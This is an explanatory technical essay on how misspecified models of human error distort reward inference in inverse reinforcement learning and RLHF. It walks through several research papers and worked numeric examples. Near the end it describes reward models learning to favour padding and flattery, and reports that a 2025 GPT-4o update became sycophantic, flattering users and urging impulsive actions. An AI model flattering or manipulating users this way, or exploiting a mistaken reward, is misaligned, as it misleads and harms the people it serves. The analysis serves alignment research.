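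The corresponding formula for short-sighted people replaces $(1-\gamma)^2$ with the product of the person's $1-\gamma$ and the observer's, and $\Delta_P$ with the gap between their discount factors. If the observer assumes a discount factor of 0.9 and the person's is 0.8, the bound is 40. Multiplying these numbers by $2/c$ gives a limit on the reward error.

The formulas show that the divergence goes to zero as the bias does. But they are too loose for a designer to use them to judge whether a model with a known flaw is good enough, so the practical case for optimism depends on the experiments.

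### Grids, a lunar lander and ten people

Hong and colleagues began with three small grids. An agent earns 3 points for reaching a goal, 1 for stopping at a nearer waypoint and nothing if it falls into lava. It moves in an unintended direction 30 percent of the time. An observer knows everything except the value of the goal, which it must infer from the agent's behaviour by assuming the agent is noisily optimal.

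Some of the simulated agents underestimated how often they would slip, so they headed for the goal when the waypoint would have been safer. Others discounted the future too steeply and settled for the waypoint. In all three grids, small divergences came with small errors in the inferred value of the goal, and the reward error grew less than proportionally with the divergence. The researchers calculated how often each agent would visit each state instead of sampling its behaviour, so the results include no error from limited data.

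The results were similar in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The observer had to infer where the pad was. Some simulated players misjudged how strongly the engines would push the craft, and others had not finished learning the game.

To test this with real behaviour, the researchers had ten people play a simplified version of the game and trained a policy to imitate them. The players tended not to allow enough for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways, especially when the pad was off-centre. The researchers treated the imitating policy as the true human policy, then gave the observer a model that followed it with probability $\alpha$ and a nearly optimal policy otherwise. As $\alpha$ rose, the divergence and the error in the inferred position of the pad both fell. There was no sign that a small flaw in the model led to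 a large error in the inference.

This is encouraging, because nobody chose the players' mistakes from a list of known biases. But the observer's model improved by mixing in more of the right answer, so every step brought it closer to the truth. A designer who adds hyperbolic discounting to a model that ignores false beliefs may not improve it so reliably. The observer also had to find only one number. In the grids, it already knew that the agent cared about the goal, the waypoint and the lava, and that the waypoint was worth 1. A designer who knew that much about a real person's values would already have solved most of the problem.

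### Which mistakes leave the answer intact

The pessimistic answer comes from *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023), which examines which wrong models of a person's behaviour still lead to the right conclusion about their reward function. It assumes an observer with unlimited data, who finds a reward function that reproduces the person's policy exactly under the assumed model. It calls the assumed model robust to a particular mistake if every reward function the observer could find this way is equivalent to the true one.

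An inferred reward function can be equivalent to the true one by two standards. The weaker standard requires only that both have the same optimal policies, while the stronger one requires that they rank all policies in the same order. The stronger standard matters for a machine that cannot find the best policy and has to choose between imperfect ones.

They apply these standards to optimality, Boltzmann rationality and maximal causal entropy, the three most common behavioural models in inverse reinforcement learning. Under maximal causal entropy, a person trades off reward against keeping their actions random over the whole task.

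| Assumed model | When the ranking of all policies comes out right | When the optimal policies come out right |
|---|---|---|
| Optimality | Not guaranteed even if the model is correct | Only if the model is correct and the person takes every optimal action with some probability |
| Boltzmann rationality | If nothing except $\beta$ is wrong | If the best action is the likeliest one in every state and every action has some probability |
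| Maximal causal entropy | If nothing except the weight on randomness is wrong | No simple condition |

The optimality model fails the stronger standard even when it is correct, because perfect behaviour reveals only which policies are best, not how the others compare. It meets the weaker standard only when it is correct. The Boltzmann model does much better on the weaker standard, because it gets the optimal policies right for anyone who makes the best choice more often than any other, whatever the pattern of their mistakes.

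A wrong $\beta$ does no harm in these results, where it is the only error. It reversed a preference in the shop because the observer there also had to subtract a bias. The results also require a single $\beta$ to apply everywhere, and it did not for the person who made some choices in a hurry and others at leisure. An observer who assumes one value for both still gets the preference within each pair of options right, and can go wrong only when comparing options from different pairs, which the person never did. Skalse and Abate's weaker standard covers only the environment in which the person was observed, and they show that none of the standard models can guarantee the right optimal policies if the dynamics or the discount factor changes.

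Several of the biases from earlier examples break even the weaker condition. The shelf's push of one unit was enough to break it. With a push of 0.3 units, B would still have been the more likely choice, and the observer would have inferred the preference correctly. At the door of the donut store, Alice is more likely to go in than to walk on to the cafe, although her utility function ranks the cafe higher. The player with a small search budget is more likely to waste the key than to keep it. The shopper who never notices the plain pack of peanuts has no chance of buying it, even if it is the best one on the shelf.

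A designer has most reason to model these biases, because people make these mistakes more often than not. Skalse and Abate leave hyperbolic discounting and prospect theory, a psychological account of how people weigh risks and losses, to later work. But their condition for the Boltzmann model applies to any true policy, so it already implies that the model fails whenever such a bias makes a worse action the most likely one.

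### Bonuses that no longer cancel

All three standard models fail both standards if the observer assumes the wrong discount factor or the wrong probabilities for the next states. Skalse and Abate found the first result surprising, because researchers usually choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily and may find it hard to work out afterwards which one a person used.

The error comes from bonuses that a person might receive for entering a state and lose on leaving it. Uncertainty about these bonuses is harmless when the model of human error is correct, but if the model has the wrong discount factor, a bonus and its later loss may not cancel.

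Suppose a person at a junction prefers left to right by one unit. The person's real discount factor is 0.9, but the observer assumes 0.95. One candidate reward function adds a bonus of 95 for entering a room on the right and a penalty of 100 for leaving it one step later. At a discount factor of 0.95, the penalty counts as 95 at the moment of entry and cancels the bonus, so the person's behaviour gives the observer no reason to reject this candidate. But if a machine plans with this candidate and the person's real discount factor, the penalty counts as only 90. Entering the room then seems to bring a net gain of 5, which outweighs the one-unit preference for left, so the machine turns right.

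A smaller mistake about the discount factor can still cause the problem if the bonus and fee are larger. If the observer assumed 0.901, a fee of 5,000 and a bonus of 4,505 would have the same effect.

Mistakes about probabilities do harm in a similar way. Suppose an action has two possible results, and the observer believes that each happens half the time. Under that belief, adding 100 to the reward for one result and subtracting 100 from the other doesn't change the average reward. If the real chances are 51 and 49 percent, the same change shifts the average by 2, and larger amounts would shift it more.

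In 2023 Skalse and Abate presumed that a nearly correct discount factor would give a nearly correct ranking of policies. They could not check this, because their two standards classify reward functions only as equivalent or not. They later returned to the question with a measure of the distance between reward functions.

### Distance in rankings

Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that the squared distance Hong and colleagues use can misrepresent how different two reward functions are. Multiplying every reward by a thousand produces a large distance but changes no decision. If A is better than B by 0.01 and the observer infers that B is better by 0.01, the distance is tiny but every decision between them is reversed.

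They instead use the STARC distance, which ignores any part of a reward function that does not affect how it ranks policies. To calculate it, they consider all the reward functions that differ from the original only by bonuses that are later subtracted, or by shifting reward between the possible results of an action without changing the average. They take the smallest of these and rescale it to length 1. After doing this for both reward functions being compared, they take half the straight-line distance between the results. A distance of 0 means that the two rank all policies in the same order, and a distance of 1 means that they rank them in opposite orders. The distance also puts an upper limit on how much a machine can lose by optimising one reward function instead of the other.

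For a single choice between two options, this process preserves only the direction of the preference. If an observer infers that A is better by 5 units when it is really better by half a unit, the distance from the truth is 0. If the observer infers that A is slightly better when B is really slightly better, the distance is 1.

Skalse and Abate use this measure to state exactly which misspecification the Boltzmann model tolerates. The STARC error stays below a given limit for every reward function if and only if the person acts like a Boltzmann-rational person whose reward function differs from the true one by no more than that limit. The shopper fits this description because they act like an unbiased person who values A one unit more than the shopper really does, and the observer infers those values. So the model never corrects for a bias it doesn't contain, and the error is small only when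 the bias amounts to a small change in the person's goals.

The paper then shows that the Boltzmann model cannot guarantee good inferences even if the person's policy always stays very close to the assumed one. The same is true of every continuous behavioural model, meaning one in which small changes in the reward function cause only small changes in behaviour. With any such model, even an arbitrarily small deviation from the assumed policy can make the inferred reward function almost as far from the true one as possible.

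When a person is nearly indifferent between A and B, a small change in their choices can reverse the preference an observer infers. If $\beta$ is 1, the person picks A 50.25 percent of the time when A is better by 0.01 and 49.75 percent of the time when B is better by 0.01, a difference of half a percentage point. A designer cannot prevent this by assuming that rewards have a certain overall size, because almost all of that size may consist of bonuses that are later subtracted.

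In this example the person would lose only 0.01 units from the mistake, but the STARC distance is still 1 because it rescales both reward functions and so ignores how much was at stake. If people who seem indifferent really are nearly indifferent, the result is less alarming than it sounds. It is more serious if they seem indifferent because, for example, they were distracted when they chose between two medical treatments. An observer who assumes a normal level of attention would then treat their choices as strong evidence that the decision hardly matters to them, when the choices are weak evidence and the decision is important.

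The results about wrong parameters are harder to dismiss. Skalse and Abate prove, contrary to what they had presumed in 2023, that an arbitrarily small error in either the discount factor or the probabilities of the next states can lead to a STARC distance of 0.5 or more. This applies to every behavioural model that ignores the corresponding kind of ambiguity, including all three standard ones, whichever discount factor or probabilities one then uses to rank the policies.

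By Skalse and Abate's formula, a distance of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees between two reward functions. They describe such functions as nearly orthogonal, or unrelated, but by the same formula unrelated functions would be about 0.71 apart. The error is still large, and in the junction example it was enough to send the machine the wrong way.

But their proof needs only one bad pair of reward functions, and that pair can be as strange as the room with a bonus of 95 and an exit fee of 100. A designer who considers such rewards implausible can exclude them, and Skalse and Abate show how this could restore a guarantee. Suppose the true reward function has a 95 percent chance of belonging to a set of likely functions, such as simple ones, and the observer always chooses from this set when it can. If the model is robust within the set, the inferred reward function has at least a 95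 percent chance of being close to the true one.

A preference for simple reward functions may help here because the observer has already assumed a planner. It could not solve Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, where the observer also had to infer the planner. But the true reward function has to be in the set the observer considers, and Skalse and Abate acknowledge that this is hard to ensure. If a designer excludes large entry bonuses and exit fees, the observer cannot learn the values of someone who really would pay a lot to enter a place and even more to leave it.

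### Why the two answers differ

Both groups studied observers with a wrong discount factor. In Hong and colleagues' grids, a small error led to a small mistake about the value of the goal. Skalse and Abate proved that an arbitrarily small error can make the inferred reward function badly wrong. Both results can be true because the observer in the grids already knew the reward for everything except the goal, so it had only one number to infer and could not add entry bonuses and exit fees.

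Hong and colleagues removed this freedom by assuming that a single set of parameters fits the data best. They describe the ambiguity of reward functions as a separate matter. Skalse and Abate object that in most real cases no single set fits best. Their results about the discount factor and the dynamics suggest that ambiguity can't be separated from misspecification, because ambiguity lets a small misspecification grow into a large error.

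The measure of distance also contributes to the disagreement, but less than Skalse and Abate's criticism might suggest. Rescaling cannot distort the results in the grids, because the waypoint's value was fixed at 1, which set the units. Rescaling the position of a landing pad doesn't make sense either. Parameter distance becomes misleading in larger problems, where some of a reward function's many parameters don't affect behaviour. Even in the grids, a small error in the goal's value could change a machine's choice if the goal and the waypoint were almost equally attractive.

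Hong and colleagues accept that the distance between the inferred and true reward parameters does not limit how badly a machine will perform. They use this measure because the machine may have to act in an unfamiliar environment, and some environments magnify small differences between the inferred and true rewards. They say nobody can derive a limit on the loss without knowing the new environment.

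The remaining difference is that the hopeful bound averages over the datasets a person would typically produce and the states they would typically visit, while Skalse and Abate's guarantee must hold for every reward function the person might have. Hong and colleagues' own worst-case result is as bleak as Skalse and Abate's. Hong and colleagues mention a similar split in earlier work on Bayesian inference, where one paper found that two similar models could lead to opposite conclusions and another found that inference was stable under a different measure of the distance between models.

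The average error is a more useful guide than the worst case if a designer has a good idea of which reward functions and situations will come up. But a machine that searches hard for the policy with the highest inferred reward seeks out situations where that reward is high rather than sampling them at random, and a mistaken exit fee or entry bonus can inflate that reward greatly. The worst case therefore deserves more weight for such a machine than for a system that only has to predict what people do next.

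Skalse and Abate also call log-concavity opaque, and note that Hong and colleagues don't establish whether it should hold under typical circumstances. The experiments support the bound in a few tasks but don't check the assumption directly. Ordinary behaviour can violate it, as in the case of the person who sometimes presses the wrong button.

Their practical advice still overlaps. Hong and colleagues want researchers to build better human models. Skalse and Abate recommend using inferred rewards cautiously, carefully examining what a system has learned, combining demonstrations with other data, and designing algorithms to withstand misspecification. A designer can follow all of this advice without deciding which kind of guarantee matters more.

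### Experts who are slightly mistaken

In a newer result, Villin and colleagues avoid some of these disagreements by directly measuring the loss, meaning how much worse a machine would do with the inferred reward function than with the true one. Their method chooses the environments in which an expert demonstrates a task. To handle the ambiguity, it works out which parts of the reward function the demonstrations can reveal in each environment and ignores the rest when it fits the data from that environment.

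If the expert follows the assumed model exactly, the machine's loss in any of the available environments shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. An unfamiliar environment may add a further loss that no number of demonstrations can remove, because parts of the reward function that never affected the expert's behaviour may start to matter. If the expert departs from the assumed model, for instance because the observer has the wrong $\beta$, the additional error depends on how far the expert falls short of the best possible policy under their own true reward function.

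The performance measure in these results includes a bonus for random behaviour, as in maximal causal entropy. With this bonus, an expert's shortfall equals Hong and colleagues' divergence, summed over the steps of the task and divided by $\beta$. For the shopper, with $\beta$ at 1, the shortfall is 0.12. A machine that learned from the shopper and was equally random would also pick A 62 percent of the time, so it would have the same shortfall.

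A machine that always took the option with the higher inferred utility would do worse. It would pick A every time and lose half a unit on each choice, while the shopper loses 0.31 units on average. The guarantee doesn't cover this machine, because it applies only to a machine that chooses as randomly as the model of the expert.

The result supports the idea that small mistakes do limited harm, as long as "small" means that they leave the person only slightly worse off. It would be reassuring for a skilled driver who sometimes brakes a little late, but much less so for a smoker who wants to quit, whose behaviour falls far short of what they value. The smoker would also gain more from a machine that accounted for this gap.

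It also assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features the designer has already listed, with a known limit on the size of the weights. The observer can therefore learn how much the expert cares about each listed feature but cannot discover a missing one. The method also requires accurate knowledge of each environment's dynamics to calculate what the expert would do there. In the paper's main experiments, the simulated experts followed the assumed model exactly, so they don't show how large the additional error would be for people with systematic biases.

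## Can the error model be learned instead of written by hand?

A neural network can learn from examples how a person plans, but only if someone provides the values behind some of the examples or assumes that the person plans well. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested both options in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. They tried to learn the bias because a designer who picks one in advance may pick the wrong one. In their example, a graduate student starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline after many late nights. The student underestimated how long the work would take, as people often do. An observer who assumes hyperbolic discounting might conclude instead that the student enjoys writing all night. A machine acting on that conclusion could delete the draft so that the student can write it again.

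### A planner made from a neural network

The learned planner takes a reward function and returns a policy, like the planner in Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. Shah and colleagues used a value iteration network, a neural network whose layers imitate repeated Bellman updates. To match the network's policy to the demonstrator's, they could adjust the network while holding the rewards fixed, or adjust the rewards while holding the network fixed.

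If the planner and the reward function are both unconstrained, the theorem applies and any reward function can fit the behaviour. Shah and colleagues therefore assume that a person plans in the same way in similar tasks, and they favour simple planners. These assumptions exclude planners that change arbitrarily between tasks, but not an anti-rational planner paired with the reversed reward. They tried two further assumptions that could exclude that pair.

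The first is that the designer knows the person's reward function in some tasks. Suppose the shopper chooses between two identical gift cards and picks the one at eye level 73 percent of the time, which is a log-odds of 1. When the card at eye level is worth one unit more, they pick it 88 percent of the time, a log-odds of 2. So $\beta$ is 1, and being at eye level affects the choice as much as one extra unit of reward. The observer can subtract this effect from the shopper's choices between products A and B, and correctly infer that B is better by half a unit. But this works only if the gift cards are worth what the designer thinks, and if shelf position affects choices between products as much as choices between cards.

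The second assumption is that the person is close to optimal. Shah and colleagues first trained the network on simulated optimal agents, used it to infer provisional rewards, and then adjusted the network and the rewards together. Starting from rationality keeps the search away from the anti-rational planner, but it would not help in the shop, where the shopper picks A, the worse product, more often than the better one. A nearly rational planner that prefers A already explains these choices, so they would not move the network away from that planner.

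### Twelve demonstrators on a grid

Shah and colleagues tested the methods on random grids of 14 by 14 squares, seven of which carried a reward or penalty. One simulated demonstrator planned optimally, and five others each had one bias. Two of these used different kinds of hyperbolic discounting, one was short-sighted, one was overconfident about where its moves would lead, and one was underconfident. Six more planned in the same six ways but chose their moves with Boltzmann noise. The researchers scored each method by the reward a machine would earn if it planned perfectly with the inferred reward function, as a percentage of the maximum possible.

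| Method | Six demonstrators without noise | Six with noise | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained to plan optimally | 87 | 47 | 67 |
| Network trained to be Boltzmann-rational | 75 | 85 | 80 |
| Learned planner, some rewards known | 87 | 92 | 90 |
| Learned planner, started near optimal | 87 | 86 | 86 |
| Exact planner instead of a network | 96 | 48 | 72 |

On average, both learned planners did better than either fixed assumption built into the same kind of network. With known rewards, the learned planner did best on the noisy hyperbolic discounters, scoring about 99 percent, compared with about 76 percent for the Boltzmann assumption. But when the demonstrators acted without noise, assuming optimality worked as well as learning. Shah and colleagues suggest that this is because most of these demonstrators still reached the best square, and a machine only has to infer which square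 that is in such a task.

They concluded that the benefit of learning the bias is "dwarfed" by the performance lost when a network that only approximates planning replaces an exact planner. For the optimal demonstrator, the exact planner scored 98 percent and the learned ones about 87. But the exact planner kept this lead only when there was little or no noise, and over all twelve demonstrators together it did much worse than the learned planners. They did not test an exact planner tuned to noisy demonstrators, which might have beaten both. Better networks would reduce the loss, so the conclusion depends partly on the technology of 2019.

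Better technology will not improve the assumptions. The method with known rewards used 8,000 demonstrations and needed the true reward function for 7,000 of them. Shah and colleagues call it a very strong assumption that people have the same bias across tasks, since people probably use different shortcuts in different domains. They recommend combining learning with what is already known about human biases. If designers knew all the biases, they say, using that knowledge would be better than learning.

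### Beliefs and preferences in economics

Economists meet a similar problem when they estimate beliefs and preferences together. Suppose a person is indifferent between \$100 if it rains tomorrow and \$200 if it stays dry. If a dollar is worth the same to them in any weather, they must think the chance of rain is two thirds. But if they sell ice cream and earn nothing on wet days, a dollar may be worth twice as much to them when it rains, in which case they think the chance of rain is one half.

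Tsakas (2021), in *Identification of misreported beliefs*, says it is well known that ordinary choices cannot reveal beliefs unless the analyst assumes that preferences do not depend on what happens. He proposes a more modest method, in which the analyst asks for a person's belief in a standard way, then uses one additional observation to tell whether the answer differs from the real belief, and in which direction. *Belief identification by proxy* (2023) notes that people in many applications care about the outcomes themselves, so the assumption Tsakas avoids is often false. A patient who bets on the success of their own operation is one example.

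Choices over time leave more unknown. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* counts what is missing even when the analyst knows the person's beliefs and discount factor. A task with ten states and three actions in each has 30 unknown rewards, but the policy provides only 20 independent numbers because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1. The analyst therefore needs one more fact per state, which can come from knowing the reward of one action in each state, called an anchor, or from a policy known to have an expected reward of zero in every state.

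For example, suppose an app can show a person a product page. The person buys 73 percent of the time and otherwise leaves. With $\beta = 1$, buying is worth one unit more than leaving. The app's designer wants to know whether to show the page, and not showing it is worth 0. On the economists' reading, in which the person has a reason for each choice, the page is worth $\ln(e^{r_{\text{buy}}} + e^{r_{\text{leave}}})$.

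| Extra fact | Reward for leaving | Reward for buying | Value of seeing the page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving is worth nothing | 0 | 1 | 1.31 |
| Choosing by coin toss averages zero | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.81 |
| Each reward is the logarithm of the choice probability | −1.31 | −0.31 | 0 |
| Leaving costs two units of willpower | −2 | −1 | −0.69 |

Every row fits the person's clicks perfectly, but the designer should show the page in the first two cases and hide it in the last. The third row uses a formula that the review calls a trivial estimator. It fits any behaviour in any task and gives every state a value of zero, so a machine that relied on it would treat every state the person could end up in as equally good.

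Economists take their extra facts from the setting. A study of serialised fiction that the review describes uses the fact that a reader who stops reading gets nothing further. A study of professional tennis uses the fact that a server wants to win the game, which let the researchers attribute poor choices to distorted beliefs. Many analysts also assume rational expectations, which means that people's beliefs match the real probabilities. This makes rewards easier to infer because it rules out mistakes in those beliefs. Other work estimates people's rewards together with the cost of paying attention, assuming that people choose the best amount of attention given its cost.

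We have no comparable fact that covers everything a person values. Doing nothing can't serve as a fixed anchor, because ignoring an advertisement and ignoring a friend's letter are not worth the same. Someone would have to specify what doing nothing is worth in each situation, and each of those values is part of the utility function that the designer hoped not to write.

We can sometimes detect a wrong anchor because it can predict the wrong behaviour when the environment changes. The review cites a field experiment in which economists fitted models to one group and used them to predict accurately how another group responded to a new policy. But such a test relies on the assumed planner. The review also finds relatively little work on people with limited rationality, or on whether their poor choices come from bad planning or false beliefs.

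### Predicting people in general

Another possibility is to skip theories of planning and train one large model on many kinds of human behaviour. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) further trained Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B on written versions of 160 psychology experiments, in which about 60,000 people made more than 10 million choices. The resulting model, Centaur, learned only to predict the participants' responses.

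Centaur predicted new participants' choices better than specialised cognitive models did in all but one experiment. It typically assigned a probability of about 64 percent to the choice a person made, compared with 57 percent for the specialised models. It also did well when the researchers changed the story around a task or added a third option. *Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026) says such models often generate behaviour that is hard to distinguish from people's, but recommends that researchers keep checking them against new human data.

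Critics doubt that Centaur behaves like a person when it has no human choices to follow. In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) used a task in which one option pays off 80 percent of the time and the other 20 percent, until the two swap halfway through 100 trials. A rule that people repeat their last choice predicts choices in this task well, because if somebody switches only once, it gets 98 of the 99 choices after the first right. But a model that made its own choices by this rule would never switch after the swap. Centaur predicted choices in this task better than the original Llama did, yet adapted less well when it made the choices itself, and in some runs it never adapted. The choices it had to predict came from a simulated learner, so the prediction result is not evidence about people.

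Namazova and colleagues also found that Centaur, unlike people, did not explore more when it had more turns left, though Binz and colleagues had reported human-like exploration in the same task. The two groups have not resolved this disagreement. According to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*, Bowers and his colleagues found that Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur models behaviour but not cognition, because it has no proposed mechanisms of thought.

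Better training could make Centaur behave more like people, but it would still not separate error from value, because the training treats an accidental choice like any other. A Centaur that imitated people perfectly would be the complete human policy that Christiano's easy goal inference problem assumes we already have.

In Shah and colleagues' grid experiments, better predictions did not always come with better inferred rewards. One version trained the planner and the rewards together without first making the planner rational. For the optimal demonstrator, it predicted 72 percent of the moves on new grids with different walls, compared with 64 percent for the version that started with a rational planner. But a machine using its inferred rewards earned less than 3 percent of the possible reward, compared with 88 percent for the version that started with a rational planner. The low score was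 the same for all twelve demonstrators, which suggests that the inferred rewards hardly depended on what the demonstrators did. The exact planner predicted only 26 percent of the moves but earned 98 percent of the reward. Several moves were often equally good, so low accuracy came partly from guessing among them.

Many psychology experiments do provide a standard for mistakes, because they reward participants with points. A designer could compare Centaur's predictions with the choices that would earn the most points and treat the difference as an error model. This is the same as Shah and colleagues' first method. It assumes that participants want points and that they make the same mistakes outside the experiment.

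A good predictor can also help people write a better model by hand. Binz and colleagues studied choices between two products that four experts of varying reliability had rated. A language model, DeepSeek-R1, generated the hypothesis that people count the favourable ratings and consult the most reliable expert only to break a tie. The researchers then looked at the choices that Centaur predicted well and this rule did not, and found that people had followed a more reliable expert against the majority. A blend of the two strategies fitted the data about as well as Centaur and was easy to understand. But somebody still has to decide whether using this blend is a mistake or a sensible way to save effort.

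### Several error models at once

A designer who cannot choose between error models could keep several and give each a prior probability. Writing $m$ for an error model, the probability of a reward function is then

$$P(R \mid D) = \sum_m P(R \mid D, m)\,P(m \mid D).$$

Evans and colleagues' program learns the error model on a small scale when it allows for both naive and sophisticated planners. Shah and colleagues suggest learning a prior over planners from many tasks, but leave it to future work.

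Data can shift probability only between models that predict different behaviour. In the shop, suppose the designer gives a probability of 0.6 to the model with no shelf bias, under which A is better by 0.5, and 0.4 to the model with a bias of one unit, under which B is better by 0.5. Both models fit the shopper's choices equally well, so their probabilities stay at 0.6 and 0.4 however many choices are observed. The designer still has to write the list of possible biases and their weights by hand. If the true bias is not on the list, more data may favour a model that predicts well but infers values badly.

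*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) uses no probability model of mistakes. For each demonstrator, the designer specifies only an upper limit on how far that person falls short of the best possible behaviour. The method keeps every reward function under which all the demonstrators stay within their limits. Adding a demonstrator can shrink this set but never enlarge it.

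Suppose one shopper picks A 90 percent of the time, another picks B 90 percent of the time, and both have the same values. The rewards for A and B are positive or zero and add up to 1. The designer declares that the first shopper loses at most 0.5 per choice on average and the second at most 0.02. If B is better, the second shopper loses a tenth of the difference on average, so B can be better by up to 0.2. If A is better, the second shopper loses nine tenths of the difference, so A can be better by only about 0.02. The evidence therefore favours B, but it would favour A to the same degree if the designer swapped the two declarations.

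The declarations are therefore the hand-written part, and Kim and colleagues assume that they do not exclude any correct reward function. More generous limits make this assumption safer but leave a larger set of possible reward functions. One of their theorems shows that this set can come close to the correct set even if no demonstrator is nearly optimal. For this to happen, the demonstrators' real shortfalls must be almost as large as their declared limits, in enough different situations to expose every badly wrong reward function. A designer who can state the limits this exactly already knows a lot about how well each person is doing by their own values.

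Kim and colleagues construct cases in which the method's set of reward functions becomes almost exactly right, while two standard methods, one based on noisy rationality and one on ranking the demonstrators, retain an error that does not shrink. But the set always includes a reward function that gives everything the same value, since nobody can fall short under it. The designer must therefore add a further preference between reward functions to choose a useful one.

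### What uncertainty is worth

A machine that keeps many candidates still has to act. In *Future directions for ambitious value learning*, Rohin Shah asks what happens once it has learned everything it can about the utility function. If it maximises expected utility, it values each action $a$ at

$$\sum_i P(U_i)\,U_i(a),$$

where the $U_i$ are the candidate utility functions that remain. This sum is itself a utility function, so the machine maximises a single function again, with all the dangers that this had before. In the shop, the average advantage of A is $0.6 \times 0.5 - 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.1$, and the machine picks A every time, even though B is better.

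Taking the average also requires a common scale, and $\beta$ affects the scale. Suppose that in one candidate the shopper has no shelf bias but is very unreliable, with $\beta$ at 0.1. The same log-odds of 0.5 then imply that A is better by 5 units. If this candidate has a probability of only 10 percent, and the correct account, in which B is better by 0.5, has the other 90 percent, A still comes out ahead by 0.05 on average. The designer can prevent this by rescaling the candidates, but has to choose how, and the shopper's behaviour does not determine which rescaling is right.

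Shah accepts that uncertainty can be useful for other reasons. For example, it gives a machine a reason to learn more before it acts, or to let people correct it. With probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, picking A now is worth 0.1 more than picking B on average. If the machine first swaps the two products on the shelf and watches, it can learn which account is right. It can then pick whichever product is better, which is worth 0.3 more on average than always picking B. The test is therefore worth up to 0.2 units, but it would have no value to a machine that was certain there was no bias.

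Uncertainty can also favour a compromise. If a third product is better than B by 0.2 under both accounts, the machine will choose it over A, whose average advantage is only 0.1. A machine certain that there was no bias would choose A and leave the shopper worse off.

Gathering information stops helping when nothing the person does would distinguish between the candidates. Steinhardt and Evans give the example of a smoker who would go on smoking even if a reliable cure were available. In that case, how much weight the machine gives to his health depends on the prior the designer wrote.

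## What error model is built into language models trained on human preferences?

Developers who train language models on human preferences usually assume that the people giving feedback make random mistakes but no systematic ones. This assumption is built into the formula that turns people's choices into scores.

The training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT, applied it to GPT-3 in three steps. The researchers first fine-tuned the model on examples of good responses. They then asked people to compare responses to the same prompt, and used these comparisons to train a reward model, a network that scores responses. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to make the language model produce higher-scoring responses, with a penalty for drifting too far from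 the fine-tuned model.

To get scores from comparisons, the second step needs a view about how raters choose. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model. If responses $A$ and $B$ have rewards $r_A$ and $r_B$, a rater prefers $A$ with probability

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}.$$

This is Boltzmann rationality for two options, with $\beta$ absorbed into the units of reward, so it allows only for random mistakes.

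Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used the formula to train simulated robots and game-playing agents from people's judgements of clips one or two seconds long. They also adjusted it by hand, assuming a 10 percent chance that a rater answers at random. They did this because people sometimes make mistakes, such as pressing the wrong button, however obvious the right answer is. The adjusted formula still treats all errors as random. The adjustment matters most when raters prefer one clip much more often than the other. If they prefer it 90 percent of the time, the original formula gives a reward difference of 2.2, and the adjusted one gives 2.8.

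Researchers have written richer models of raters for testing algorithms. *B-Pref* (2021) simulates raters who give more weight to the end of a clip or sometimes give the opposite of their intended answer. A learning algorithm that works well with such raters may be more robust, but a designer cannot learn from the simulation which flaws real raters have.

Anca Dragan, who co-wrote several of the papers on misspecified human models, called the standard formula "completely wrong" in her 2023 talk *Optimized Misalignment*, though she allowed that it can be useful.

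### From a slight lean to a long answer

Suppose raters compare answers that differ only in padding. Each extra hundred words makes an answer worse for its reader by 0.2 units, but also makes the answer look more thorough, which adds 0.3 to the log-odds that a rater chooses it. When two answers differ by a hundred words, raters pick the longer one 52 percent of the time. The Bradley-Terry model has no term for looking thorough, so the trained reward model assigns a hundred words of padding a value of 0.1 units.

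A 52 percent preference sounds harmless, but the third step of training amplifies it. That step maximises the average reward minus a penalty, which is a constant $\kappa$ times the divergence from the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The best policy is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\kappa}\right),$$

where $x$ is the prompt and $y$ the response. If the starting model's answers average 300 words and follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 100, the new average is $300 + 100 \times 0.1/\kappa$. With $\kappa$ at 0.1 this is 400 words. With $\kappa$ at 0.02 it is 800, and the padding costs the reader a whole unit of value. A designer who had subtracted the raters' lean would have found that padding is worth −0.2, and training with $\kappa$ at 0.1 would have shortened the average answer to 100 words.

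Flattery can enter the reward in the same way, and it is harder to measure than length. Dragan (2024), in *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, gives three more hypothetical cases. In the first, raters like a few emojis, so the trained model puts them everywhere. In the second, raters prefer a convincing answer to a factual one because they don't know the facts. In the third, someone with an addiction approves of the response that feeds it and dislikes the one that would help them quit. Dragan recommends that systems stay uncertain about the reward, because a rater's approval of a few emojis is little evidence of what they would think of many. She adds that this does not deal with systematically biased feedback, which will still lead to wrong inferences.

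Checking the trained model with the same kind of rater may not reveal the problem. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) notes that such a check shows only that training fitted the model to the raters' judgements, not that those judgements capture what the developers care about. The paper also reports that raters disagreed significantly even when they understood the task similarly and were trying to be consistent. Random noise can represent this disagreement, but not a bias that the raters share.

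### The flattering version of GPT-4o

OpenAI ran into this kind of problem with ChatGPT. According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released on 25 April 2025 made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

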